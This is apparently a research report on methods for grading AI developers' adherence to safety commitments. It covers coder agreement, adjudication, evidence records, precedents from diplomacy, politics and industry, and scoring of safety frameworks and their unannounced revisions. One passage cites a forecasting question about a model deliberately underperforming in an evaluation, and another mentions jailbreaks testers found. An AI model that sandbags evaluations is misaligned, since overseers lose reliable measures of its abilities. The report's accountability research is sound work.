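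There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement between coders. Akhtar applies Krippendorff's thresholds, under which an alpha of at least 0.80 is reliable and one from 0.667 to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Landis and Koch's popular scale for kappa calls 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called these divisions completely arbitrary. McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out, calls 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate". A result of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "moderate" on McHugh's, while Krippendorff's thresholds would allow only tentative conclusions from it.

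Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" do not carry over from one measure of agreement to another. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, the same psychiatric ratings produced a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which Landis and Koch's scale would label "moderate" and "substantial" respectively. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using that scale to interpret AC1. Graders should choose the measure and the threshold before scoring, so that they cannot later pick the pair that makes agreement look strongest.

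Kappa is also imprecise when there are few scores, and scoring six companies on the four layers of the 2026 White House accord would produce only 24. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 from 24 scores and acknowledges that the margin of error is wide. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, a health-policy study with 36 scores, did not calculate kappa on the grounds that the result was more likely to mislead than inform. That is reasonable, but a study that small can still publish both coders' original scores.

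### What the third coder adds

Measures of agreement do not show how often the final scores are right, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. Suppose each of two coders is right on 85% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both would be right on 72.25% of items (0.85 × 0.85), only one would be right on 25.5% (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and both would be wrong on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15).

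The adjudicator sees only the 25.5% of items on which the two coders disagree. If the adjudicator is also right 85% of the time, this adds 21.7 percentage points to the 72.25% that both coders got right, for a final accuracy of about 93.9%. The error rate falls from 15% for a single coder to about 6%. On yes/no items, the result is the same as if three coders graded everything and the majority decided, because a third vote cannot overturn a unanimous pair. But the adjudicator reads only about a quarter of the items.

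These two coders would agree on 74.5% of items. If half the correct answers were yes, and the coders were equally accurate on both answers, their kappa would be 0.49, well below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions. Final scores can therefore be mostly right even when kappa before adjudication is mediocre.

The figure of 93.9% is probably optimistic even if the errors are independent, since the items on which coders split tend to be the hard ones. How much adjudication helps depends on how often it gets those items right:

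| How the splits are settled | Right on split items | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 85.0% |
| The senior of two equally accurate coders always prevails | 50% | 85.0% |
| Third coder who finds the disputed items harder | 70% | 90.1% |
| Third coder as accurate as on any other item | 85% | 93.9% |
| Discussion in which the coder who is right always persuades the other | 100% | 97.75% |

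Many studies let the two coders discuss each split until they agree. Discussion can work better than adjudication because both coders already know the item, and one can point out a sentence the other missed. To beat an adjudicator who is right 85% of the time, the coders would have to resolve more than 85% of their splits correctly. But if the junior coder always gives way, the final scores are just the senior coder's, and the junior coder's scores are used only to measure agreement.

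Readers usually can't tell which of these happened. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the authors divided the material among themselves, had another author cross-check each assignment, and resolved disagreements through discussion. This arrangement is common and saves work, but it doesn't show how often someone deferred to a more senior colleague. Cross-checking is also weaker than blind scoring if the checker can see the first answer.

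The same risk arises when one of the original coders also adjudicates. Akhtar made the final decision on 309 disputed scores and had been the first coder for all of them. Written notes setting out both scores, the relevant rule and the evidence reduced the risk, but an adjudicator from outside the pair would have been better. *Protection Is Not One Event* required an outside adjudicator for every disputed record.

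Zhu (2026) had a similar conflict of interest in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies change their safety frameworks. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and decided the disputed scores. One code recorded whether a company had announced each change. In the first round of adjudication, Zhu altered 56 of these codes, 46 of them from "silent" to "partially announced", which weakened the case that companies leave changes unmentioned. Reporting the direction of such alterations is an easy safeguard that any adjudicator could adopt.

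In the study by Leung and colleagues, three coders discussed each disagreement and chose the more conservative code if they could not resolve it. This rule prevents a coder's seniority from deciding the result, but it pushes every unresolved item in the same direction. A study grading adherence would also need to define "conservative", since it could mean either giving a company the benefit of the doubt or withholding credit until the company provides proof.

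It seems sensible to combine the methods. Coders could correct plain slips, such as a misread date, in writing and send every difference of judgement to the adjudicator. The adjudicator would still have a lot of influence, deciding about a quarter of the scores in the example above, and a lenient one could raise every company's grade. Publishing how often the adjudicator sided with each coder would let readers look for leniency, and a second adjudicator could repeat a sample of the decisions.

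### Shared errors and the expert report

That calculation assumes that the coders make their mistakes independently. Suppose the expert report is misleading on 10 of every 100 items, so that a coder who reads it correctly gives the wrong score. For example, it might say that outside testers examined a model before release when they had examined an earlier version. If all three coders still read the report correctly 85% of the time, final accuracy falls from 93.9% to 85.1%, about what a single coder would achieve with an accurate report.

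The agreement rate remains exactly 74.5%, so the reliability figures don't reveal the errors. Both coders give the same wrong answer on about seven of the ten misleading items, so the adjudicator never sees these. The other two or three reach the adjudicator, who relies on the same report and will usually side with the coder it misled.

Missing evidence has much the same effect. Akhtar's second coder initially scored 49 of the 134 systems from abstracts, secondary descriptions or memory. After Akhtar supplied the full papers, the second coder's new scores differed from the settled ones on 73 of 392 items (19%), and Akhtar accepted 72 of the changes. Some changes may have been second thoughts, since the coder had by then seen the earlier disputes. Still, first-round agreement had been no lower for these systems than for the ones the second coder had read about in full, though the comparison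 is rough because the two groups contained different papers.

Coders can share errors even when the evidence is sound. A faulty rule in the codebook leads everyone who follows it to make the same mistake. Training can also cause shared errors, because a pilot discussion teaches both coders to read a clause the same way, which raises their agreement even if that reading is wrong. People with the same professional background may overlook the same things, and language models may too. Two models that Zhu used as second coders agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.79) more closely than with the study's final scores (0.59 and 0.60) on whether a company had announced a change, but the other codes did not show this pattern.

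When both coders work from one expert report, double coding tests only how they read the report, not the report itself. Leung and colleagues gave their three coders the same pack of evidence. If the pack had omitted an important exclusion from an insurance policy, perfect agreement among the coders would not have revealed the omission. This limitation matters more when grading AI developers, because the specialist decides which company statements to believe, which experts to consult and when to stop looking.

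A second specialist can test the first one's report by investigating the same company without seeing that report. If each report were misleading on 10% of items and their errors were independent, both would be misleading on only 1% of items. On another 18%, only one would be misleading, and the grader could investigate the conflict.

The cheapest way to use two reports is to give one to each coder. If the coders then disagree, the cause could be the evidence in the reports or how each coder read it, and the adjudicator would need both reports to find out which. A fuller design has two coders score each report. If each pair agrees on a score but the two pairs' scores differ, the reports must differ. This design takes four coders and two specialists for each company, which may be too expensive for every indicator. A grader could commission the second report only for a random sample of indicators,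 plus any indicator for which the first report relies entirely on the company's word.

The errors of two reports would not be fully independent. Two specialists who rely on the same system card will repeat any mistake in it. The second should therefore start from different material where possible, such as outside test results, court filings or interviews with former employees. But some facts are known only inside the company, and a second outsider can't establish them any better than the first.

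### A record that others can check

To make the scores traceable, a grader should publish at least the following:

| Part of the record | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The codebook, with dated amendments | Whether a rule changed after scoring began |
| The expert reports, with a saved copy or fingerprint of each source | Whether the coders used the same document the reader has |
| Each coder's original scores, with reasons | The agreement rate, kappa and alpha |
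| A quotation or exact passage for each score | Whether the evidence supports the score |
| The adjudicator's decisions and reasons | How the grader settled each dispute, and in whose favour |
| A log of corrections and withheld material | What changed after publication, and what readers cannot see |

Zhu's study is a good model for much of this. Zhu saved every version of the companies' safety frameworks that could still be retrieved and computed a hash for each file, a short string of characters that changes if the file is altered in any way. This was useful because companies had changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label. In such a case, a grader who had recorded only a version label could not show which text the coders had used.

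Zhu's scores come with word-for-word quotations, and 2,130 checks confirmed that these matched the source documents. As Zhu notes, the checks establish only that the quotations are accurate. Similarly, a hash can show that a document hasn't been changed, but not that it was true. Zhu also released the scores, the adjudicator's notes and the computer code for the statistics, and reported the main results under both the earlier and final codes. Zhu promised to correct any code that a developer could show to be wrong. Other researchers can recalculate every figure, but to test the scores they would have to code the documents again.

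Some evidence, especially about security, has to stay confidential. Navaie proposes that researchers who withhold material publish a log stating what they withheld, why, who may see it and when they will reconsider. If coders grading adherence kept such a log, readers could tell which scores they can verify and which they have to accept on trust. Navaie also recommends a public channel for reporting errors, with the replies kept on record. A company could use it to challenge a score, and everyone else could judge the objection.

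### Studies that come close

We found no study of AI developers that combines all of these steps, though one may exist. The studies we found each use some of them. Wang and colleagues had two authors independently score all 480 combinations of company and indicator for the White House commitments. But they developed their criteria as they scored and discovered disagreements, so they had no frozen codebook. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of the initial disagreements, along with differences in how much detail the companies had published.

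Zhu's study comes closest to this design in its record-keeping. Zhu froze the codebook for the reliability checks, used traceable documents and documented the disputes. But the study measures how companies changed their promises, not whether they kept them, and no human other than Zhu coded the material. Leung and colleagues had three people independently score each item from the same body of evidence, which resembles coding from an expert report. However, they studied insurers' products and settled disputes by discussion.

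Forecasting questions could also have used this design, since they fix the wording and deadline in advance and someone must later decide what happened, but no known question has been resolved by independent coders from expert reports. Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are close to indicators of adherence. RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked how many of those developers would express an intention to follow the G7 code of conduct before 2025, and the answer was one. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, asked about three developers, and the question resolved yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

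Some questions leave the verdict to the organisations involved. One in *research questions*, a collection of forecasting questions about AI, is whether a developer or a recognised auditor will confirm by the end of 2027 that a model, without being told to, deliberately underperformed in an evaluation. A codebook could borrow the question's precise definition and list of accepted sources. However, the question resolves yes only if a named developer or auditor confirms a case, so a case that a developer found and kept quiet about would count towards a no unless an auditor reported it. It can also resolve yes on a private confirmation whose details never become public, so readers could not check the answer.

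## Graded promises in diplomacy, politics and industry

Researchers scored unenforceable promises long before AI developers made any. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded governments on their summit commitments every year since 1996. Political scientists check whether parties carry out their election pledges, and country researchers for the Open Government Partnership report on governments' promises of openness. Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit project, compares technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. The programmes handle missing evidence differently, and only some test whether a second scorer would agree with the first.

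### Summit commitments

The Toronto-based G7 Research Group is a network of volunteer students, scholars and professionals. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the group's method. A sentence in a summit communiqué counts as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future and agreed by all the leaders. Whether it is binding depends largely on the verb. "Pledge" and "promise" qualify, "welcome" does not, and "should" qualifies only in some contexts. The group's coders therefore face the same difficulty with "should" as graders of the Seoul commitments.

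A summit produces far more commitments than volunteers can check. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments that the leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The group chooses commitments mainly for importance and for balance between subjects. Its secondary criteria favour commitments for which reliable information exists and scoring rules are easy to write. These secondary criteria are practical, but they probably exclude some of the promises that are vaguest or hardest to observe, so the average score may not hold for the other 128.

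Each government gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance and −1 for failure. It gets 0 for work in progress, or if something outside the executive branch, such as a constitutional limit, stood in the way. The group often converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A partly kept promise is therefore worth 50%, and a government that partly kept everything and completed nothing would also score 50%. Counting the individual marks behind four of the 2025 results shows how much the percentage hides:

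| Member | +1 | 0 | −1 | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| United States | 12 | 5 | 3 | 73% |
| France | 11 | 7 | 2 | 73% |
| Japan | 7 | 12 | 1 | 65% |

Japan got full marks on seven of twenty promises but scored 65%, which a reader could easily take to mean that it kept about two in three. The United States and France have the same score, although the United States both kept and broke more promises than France.

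The average across all members was 80%. Every member got full marks on four commitments, all broadly worded, including one on "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature". Almost any government can point to something it did for nature in the past year, and a coder can hardly refuse it credit. A promise to develop a road map for the trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria, had the lowest average, −0.38, and no member got +1 for it. Broad wording does not guarantee a good score, however, since a promise to support countries facing debt challenges averaged only +0.13.

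The rules on missing evidence are inconsistent. The Global Governance Program's manual requires an analyst who has exhausted every source and found nothing to score −1 and list the places searched. The report template at the back of the same manual has analysts leave items without data out of the average. A government that fully kept twelve of twenty promises and left no evidence of what it did about the other eight would score 60% under the first rule and 100% under the second. The manual acknowledges that incomplete information tends to lower scores.

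One person drafts the scoring rules for every commitment in a given year to keep them consistent, and colleagues review the drafts. A named analyst then researches each country, weighs its actions as a whole and proposes a score. The manual's chapters on measurement and report writing describe no blind second score and give no agreement rate. This is the method's main weakness, because different analysts cover different countries, and a gap between France's and Germany's scores could come from the analysts. The group relies instead on corrections after publication. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen invite comments and say they can revise scores if new material appears, but they never say who gave the feedback, so readers can't tell whether a government lobbied for its own grade.

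Analysts also prioritize governments' own press releases because no third party has interpreted them. In *Towards a more accountable G20?*, Hilbrich and Schwab (2018) examine the reports that the G20 publishes on its own work. They observe that governments know most about what they have done but tend to play up successes, and that requiring every member to approve a report makes this worse. Toronto's analysts improve on self-assessment by reaching their own verdicts, but much of their evidence still comes from the governments they grade.

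### Election pledges

Researchers who study election pledges have tested whether their coders agree. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in twelve countries. Coders first find the pledges in a party's manifesto, then decide whether the party fulfilled each one fully, partially or not at all. A statement counts as a pledge only if evidence could show whether the party did what it said, which excludes statements such as "We support fair treatment for all."

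A manuscript version of the paper (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) describes a reliability test for each step. In the first test, nine researchers independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto. Together they identified 99, and the average agreement between pairs of researchers was 74%. In the second test, seven researchers scored the fulfilment of 40 pledges, five from each of eight countries. The specialist on each country gave the others the evidence, translated where necessary, without revealing a verdict. The average agreement was 93%.

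It therefore seems harder to agree on what a party promised than on whether it kept the promise, which fits the trouble Wang and colleagues had with the wording of the White House commitments. But the gap between 74% and 93% exaggerates the difference, because the two tests differed in other ways. In the first, a statement marked by only one of the nine researchers counted against every pair, including pairs in which neither had marked it. The second used only pledges that had already been judged testable.

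The 93% agreement rate is also not corrected for chance. Even if 80% of the marks had fallen in one category and the rest had been split evenly between the other two, kappa would still be about 0.79, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. More seriously, everyone worked from the specialist's evidence, so the test could not reveal a law or a budget line that the specialist had missed. Petry and Duval, who study Canadian parties, warn more broadly that subjective judgement about what counts as a pledge, and about what counts as keeping it, may undermine both reliability and validity.

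Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges in the manuscript's data, and the figure for British governing parties was 86%. Yet Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. In a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, Mueller attributes the contradiction partly to the information voters receive and partly to scholars and citizens defining pledges differently. A grader of AI companies could run into the same problem. If the public regards "we take safety seriously" as the promise, a score based on whether the company published a document on time will look like an evasion.

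Promises to leave something as it was can raise an adherence score. Of the 8,547 pledges by governing parties, 755 were of this kind, and parties at least partly kept 89% of them. Without them, the overall rate falls from 59% to about 56%. The effect is small because such pledges were rare, but it could be large for a company that mostly promised to continue what it already did. Graders could mark those promises and report them separately.

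The other result is that 45% of German opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, even though those parties held no executive office. Some of their pledges matched the government's, and others were probably things any government would have done. Fulfilment alone is therefore weak evidence that the party that made the promise caused the outcome.

### Country reports and company feedback

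The Open Government Partnership is the closest precedent for scoring promises from expert reports. Member governments write action plans of reforms they promise to carry out, such as publishing more data or consulting citizens. The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then commissions researchers to find out what happened. According to the Open Government Partnership (2019), national experts in 43 countries wrote 43 reports in the mechanism's first 18 months.

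An early edition of the Open Government Partnership's *IRM Procedures Manual* describes two reports for each two-year plan. The first, after a year, covered how the government drew up the plan and began to carry it out. The second covered whether the government had completed its commitments and whether it had become more open. A later edition has separate codes for these last two questions, one for completion and one headed "Did it open government?" The completion scale ran from not started, through limited and substantial, to complete.

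The separate codes for completion and openness are worth copying. A government that promised a website for public spending data, and launched one that nobody could search, would get full marks for completion and a low mark for openness. With a single score, coders would have to either credit the website or ignore it. The current manual, the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), still has one set of indicators for reviewing a plan and another for its results.

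The researchers also gather evidence that a coder at a desk would miss. The Open Government Partnership says they start with documents online and in government repositories, then interview people in the country. Governments, civil society groups and the public can comment on the drafts, and a panel of international experts is meant to protect the mechanism's independence. Comments help catch errors of fact, but they don't replace a second blind score, and the government under review usually has the most staff to argue with the verdict. No agreement rate for these codes seems to be publicly available.

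Ranking Digital Rights' 2018 Corporate Accountability Index covered 22 internet, mobile and telecommunications companies. Researchers split each indicator into elements and gave full credit for full disclosure, half for partial disclosure and none if they found no disclosure. If an element did not apply to a company, they left it out of that company's average.

One team of researchers collected the evidence and proposed scores, and a second team checked their work. Staff then settled the differences and compared each indicator across all the companies, so that the same kind of sentence earned the same credit. The companies could respond to their preliminary results before staff made a second comparison and set the final scores. Comparing across companies addresses a problem that remains in Toronto's method, where a strict analyst can lower one country's score. But the second team could see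 the first team's answers, so its check was not blind double coding.

Company feedback can help graders find published policies that they overlooked. But companies can also argue for a generous reading, and those with large policy departments can do this better than small companies can. Graders can limit the influence of such arguments by changing a score only when the company points to public evidence, and by publishing the exchange.

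The index's main limitation is that it measures disclosure, so a company could earn full credit for describing a procedure for handling government demands for user data, even if it ignored that procedure in practice. The project also largely set its own standard, drawing on human rights principles, so a low score did not necessarily mean that a company had broken a promise.

### Responsible Care and its emissions

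In the chemical industry, researchers could compare a promise with its results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's reputation collapsed. Later that decade, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, which required members to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members reported their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association required no independent check and did not punish companies that fell behind.

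King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used emissions rather than the codes to examine whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other chemical companies. American law requires many industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry.

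King and Lenox found no evidence that members of the programme improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Members' emissions fell during these years, so a study of members alone could have credited the programme with progress that was also happening elsewhere. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from a programme's good reputation while leaving the work to others.

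A score based on documented steps could easily have missed this. The codes mostly covered management practices, such as written policies, training and regular reviews, and coders would have looked for documents showing that these existed. A member with all the documents would have scored highly however much it polluted, while a company outside the programme without them would have scored badly even if it had replaced its most toxic solvent.

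Emissions data cannot show whether members ignored the codes or followed them to little effect. The first would be a failure to adhere, which calls for inspections, and the second a poor promise, which calls for better codes. Researchers would need to measure both adherence and emissions to tell these apart. The comparison between members and non-members is also imperfect, because companies chose whether to join the association and members tended to be larger. King and Lenox adjusted for several such differences, but members may have differed in ways that the data did not capture. Toxic releases also cover only part of what Responsible Care promised, which also included safer transport and better communication with neighbours.

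### What carries over to AI developers

Many of the older programmes' working practices would suit the grading of AI companies. Toronto lists every source its analysts searched without success, which would let a developer see at once which document the grader had missed. Its analysts also add a general rule to their manual whenever a new commitment raises a new problem, so later teams do not have to settle the same question again. The pledge researchers' second test could be used as it stands to pilot scoring from expert reports. Comparing companies with one another, as Ranking Digital Rights does, takes little work when there are only a few of them.

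The Toronto rule, which scores missing evidence as −1, works poorly for AI developers. Governments act mostly through laws, budgets and treaties, which they normally publish. If an analyst searches thoroughly and finds no sign that a country ratified a treaty, it almost certainly did not, and −1 is a fair score. A developer's controls on who can copy its model weights leave no such public record. Scoring silence as failure would penalise a company for keeping its defences secret, though it would also give companies a reason to disclose more. Some promises, such as publishing a safety framework, are as visible as a treaty. When evidence is missing, a grader could score −1 for promises that can only be kept in public and mark the others "insufficient evidence".

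Toronto's practice of giving a zero when outside obstacles block a commitment is also seldom appropriate for grading companies. A prime minister may sincerely propose a law and lose the vote in parliament, but a developer's management seldom faces such an obstacle when it decides how long to test a model. Pressure from a competitor's release is a reason for breaking a promise, and the grader can record it beside the score. The Global Governance Program itself accepts that breaking a commitment may sometimes be wise, if conditions have changed dramatically or new knowledge has appeared. That concerns the quality of the promise and should not change the score for adherence.

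Timing and scope are also harder. Summits happen about once a year, which gives Toronto's analysts a natural period to assess. AI companies release models every few weeks, and may test one thoroughly and rush the next. When an indicator depended on a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship as of 31 December 2024, and acknowledged that the commitments might cover other models. Companies probably test their flagships most carefully, so scores based only on those will tend to be generous. Sampling a few lesser releases as well would show whether companies keep their promises on models that get less attention.

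The comparison that made the Responsible Care study so informative is the hardest to reproduce for AI developers. King and Lenox had many plants inside and outside the programme, and a legal register with comparable emissions data for all of them every year. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, nearly all have signed some commitment, and no register records how dangerous their models are. The worst harms that the commitments are meant to prevent are also rare or have never happened. A chemical company's yearly emissions are some evidence of how careful it is, but a year without an AI catastrophe is little evidence that developers are careful, because most years would pass without one even if they were careless.

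## Scoring written safety frameworks and their revisions

Graders of AI developers have worked mostly from documents because they have no register of harm to consult. The simplest check is whether each company that signed the Seoul commitments published the safety framework it promised.

### Counting the frameworks

Four companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, and twelve of the twenty have published a framework. An early edition of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven frameworks but not yet one from NVIDIA. Zhu found twelve in September 2026, so the total had barely changed in the year and a half after the deadline. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI have published none.

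Of the remaining two signatories, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately from the companies with a framework for severe risks. The text of the promise in AGORA supports this, since it specifies a framework "focused on severe risks". A lenient coder might still credit both documents, which would raise the share of signatories counted as having published a framework from 60% to 70%.

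The share of companies that published on time depends on whether "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" means by the summit's opening or by its end. According to the dates in Zhu's list of documents, ten companies had published a framework by 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, if xAI's draft counts. Cohere's framework is dated a day later and NVIDIA's a week later, so Cohere was on time only if the deadline was the end of the summit.

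The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen signatories and announced the results nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published a document, because publication was only one component. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade.

These letter grades are harder to interpret than a count. If ten companies fell short on some component, the other six presumably did not, yet none of them earned more than a B-. The grades must reflect something besides fulfilment, probably the group's complaint that every company's risk thresholds were vague. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic broke part of its promise or kept a promise that the graders considered weak. The announcement also mentions no second scorer.

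### Sixty-five criteria, twelve texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), scored the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks.

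Each criterion has a checklist and a seven-step scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company that disputes a score can therefore see which passages the scorer relied on.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 of the United Arab Emirates at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark and point out that the older industries had decades to develop their practices. To show what was already feasible, they combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

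The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve scores is likely to be one that the scorer set too high by mistake. Suppose all twelve frameworks deserve 25% on a criterion, and the scorer gives 25% three times in five, 10% one time in five and 50% one time in five. The chance that at least one company gets 50% is 93%, so the ceiling on that criterion would average about 48% instead of 25%.

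Stelling and colleagues did not measure agreement between scorers, so the size of such errors is unknown. One researcher gave the first scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another gave the first scores for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team repeated this until few disagreements remained. The team could not have calculated a meaningful agreement rate, kappa or alpha from this process, because the reviewers were checking existing scores instead of scoring the items blind.

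The review makes comparisons between companies fairer, but small gaps in their scores still mean little. If all criteria had equal weight, raising OpenAI from 25% to 50% on three of them would put it ahead of Anthropic. The researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed".

Comparisons between the four groups of criteria are weaker still, because a different person gave the first scores for governance. The peer ceiling was 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. But the gap could also come from the scorers. A scorer who readily gives 0% and 90% will produce a higher ceiling than one who mostly stays between 10% and 50%, even if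 their medians are similar, as they were here (20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis).

SaferAI also helped write the G42 framework that came third. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check their published reasons for favouritism. It would have been a better safeguard to have a second scorer from outside SaferAI score a sample of the criteria blind, which could also have provided the missing agreement rate.

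### A high score for a promise

These scores rate the promises in the frameworks, not whether companies kept them. xAI, for example, received 75%, the joint highest score, for committing to tell the public about its risk assessments. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. xAI's framework was still a draft at the time of that release, in July 2025. The missing card would count against xAI in a grade of adherence, but it doesn't affect a score for the framework's text.

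A written framework can also understate what a company does. In research from 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers that nobody has yet listed. The researchers who scored the frameworks gave no credit for papers like this because the company may have since abandoned the experiment, while a framework is a standing commitment. That rule is reasonable for scoring promises, but a study of adherence would have to find out whether the red-teaming continued.

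Leaving conduct out can change the ranking. Meta scored 21% on its framework, just ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which scores more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Companies outside the five leading model developers also achieved the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are years away from a dangerous threshold will not soon have to act on its promises about what it will do at that point.

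The scores are still useful for grading adherence because they show which promises can be graded. Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary phrases such as "may consider". If a company writes that it may pause development, it keeps its word whether it pauses or not, so even a coder with full access to the company could find no breach. "Will consider" is only slightly better. A company that never discussed a pause would have broken that promise, but probably only internal records could show it.

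Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework stated that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. A coder could ask for that update and mark the promise broken if there was none. Version 3.0 says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", so a missing update may only mean the company did not think one was necessary.

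Other wording also makes adherence hard to score. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a coder would need to know what every rival model could do. Anthropic promised to "develop plans" for auditing its security, which almost any plan would satisfy. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without one, coders have no agreed way to decide whether the six jailbreaks testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex were too many.

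A few promises were easy to score. Naver promised to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and received 90% for evaluation frequency. A coder would need only the evaluation dates and a measure of performance.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for companies' own learning than for holding companies to account. Flexible wording makes sense for learning, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. But California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a new reason to write that they "may" take a step rather than that they "will".

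### Revisions that companies did not explain

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and the team had to score the affected criteria again. Some of the new wording was weaker, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. Zhu turned this problem into a measure by comparing what changed in each revision with what the company told readers about it. The study follows 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies.

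Zhu counts as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". A description of current practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a strong commitment. Definitions, remarks about risks in general and reports of past tests do not count. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment;
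- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who carries it out;
- how strongly it binds the company;
- what the company will disclose;
- what happens as a result.

A revision that rewords a commitment without changing its force is not material. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the developer had committed to that item, but not if it begins with "for example", because the item only illustrated a rule that still applies. Graders could use this distinction for any commitment that contains a list.

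For each material change, Zhu then considered a reader who saw only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. The change was announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. These examples show the difference:

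| Change | What the company's account contained | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a similarly risky system without comparable ones | A numbered item stating this | Announced |
| Google DeepMind replaced "e.g. 2x" faster AI progress than in 2020–2024 with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A remark that it had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partly announced |
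| OpenAI dropped its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Nothing about outside access | Silent |

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed, and together those eight made 392 material changes. Under a strict reading, which treats partly announced changes as silent, 252 (64%) were silent. Under a lenient reading, which counts only changes the account did not identify at all, 118 (30%) were silent. For the 134 partly announced changes, the company said which area had changed but not how.

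Both rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a changelog mentions a section in which three commitments changed, splitting them into three rows can produce three silent changes where a coarser count would find one. When Zhu counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if the account mentioned any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. The finer count is more useful for grading adherence because graders score individual commitments.

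Long explanations did not reliably help readers. Anthropic's account of its move from version 2.2 to 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent under the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long, and its strict rate of 48% was the lowest of the eight. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its other revisions. Zhu traced one of these and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which were not announced in the accompanying prose.

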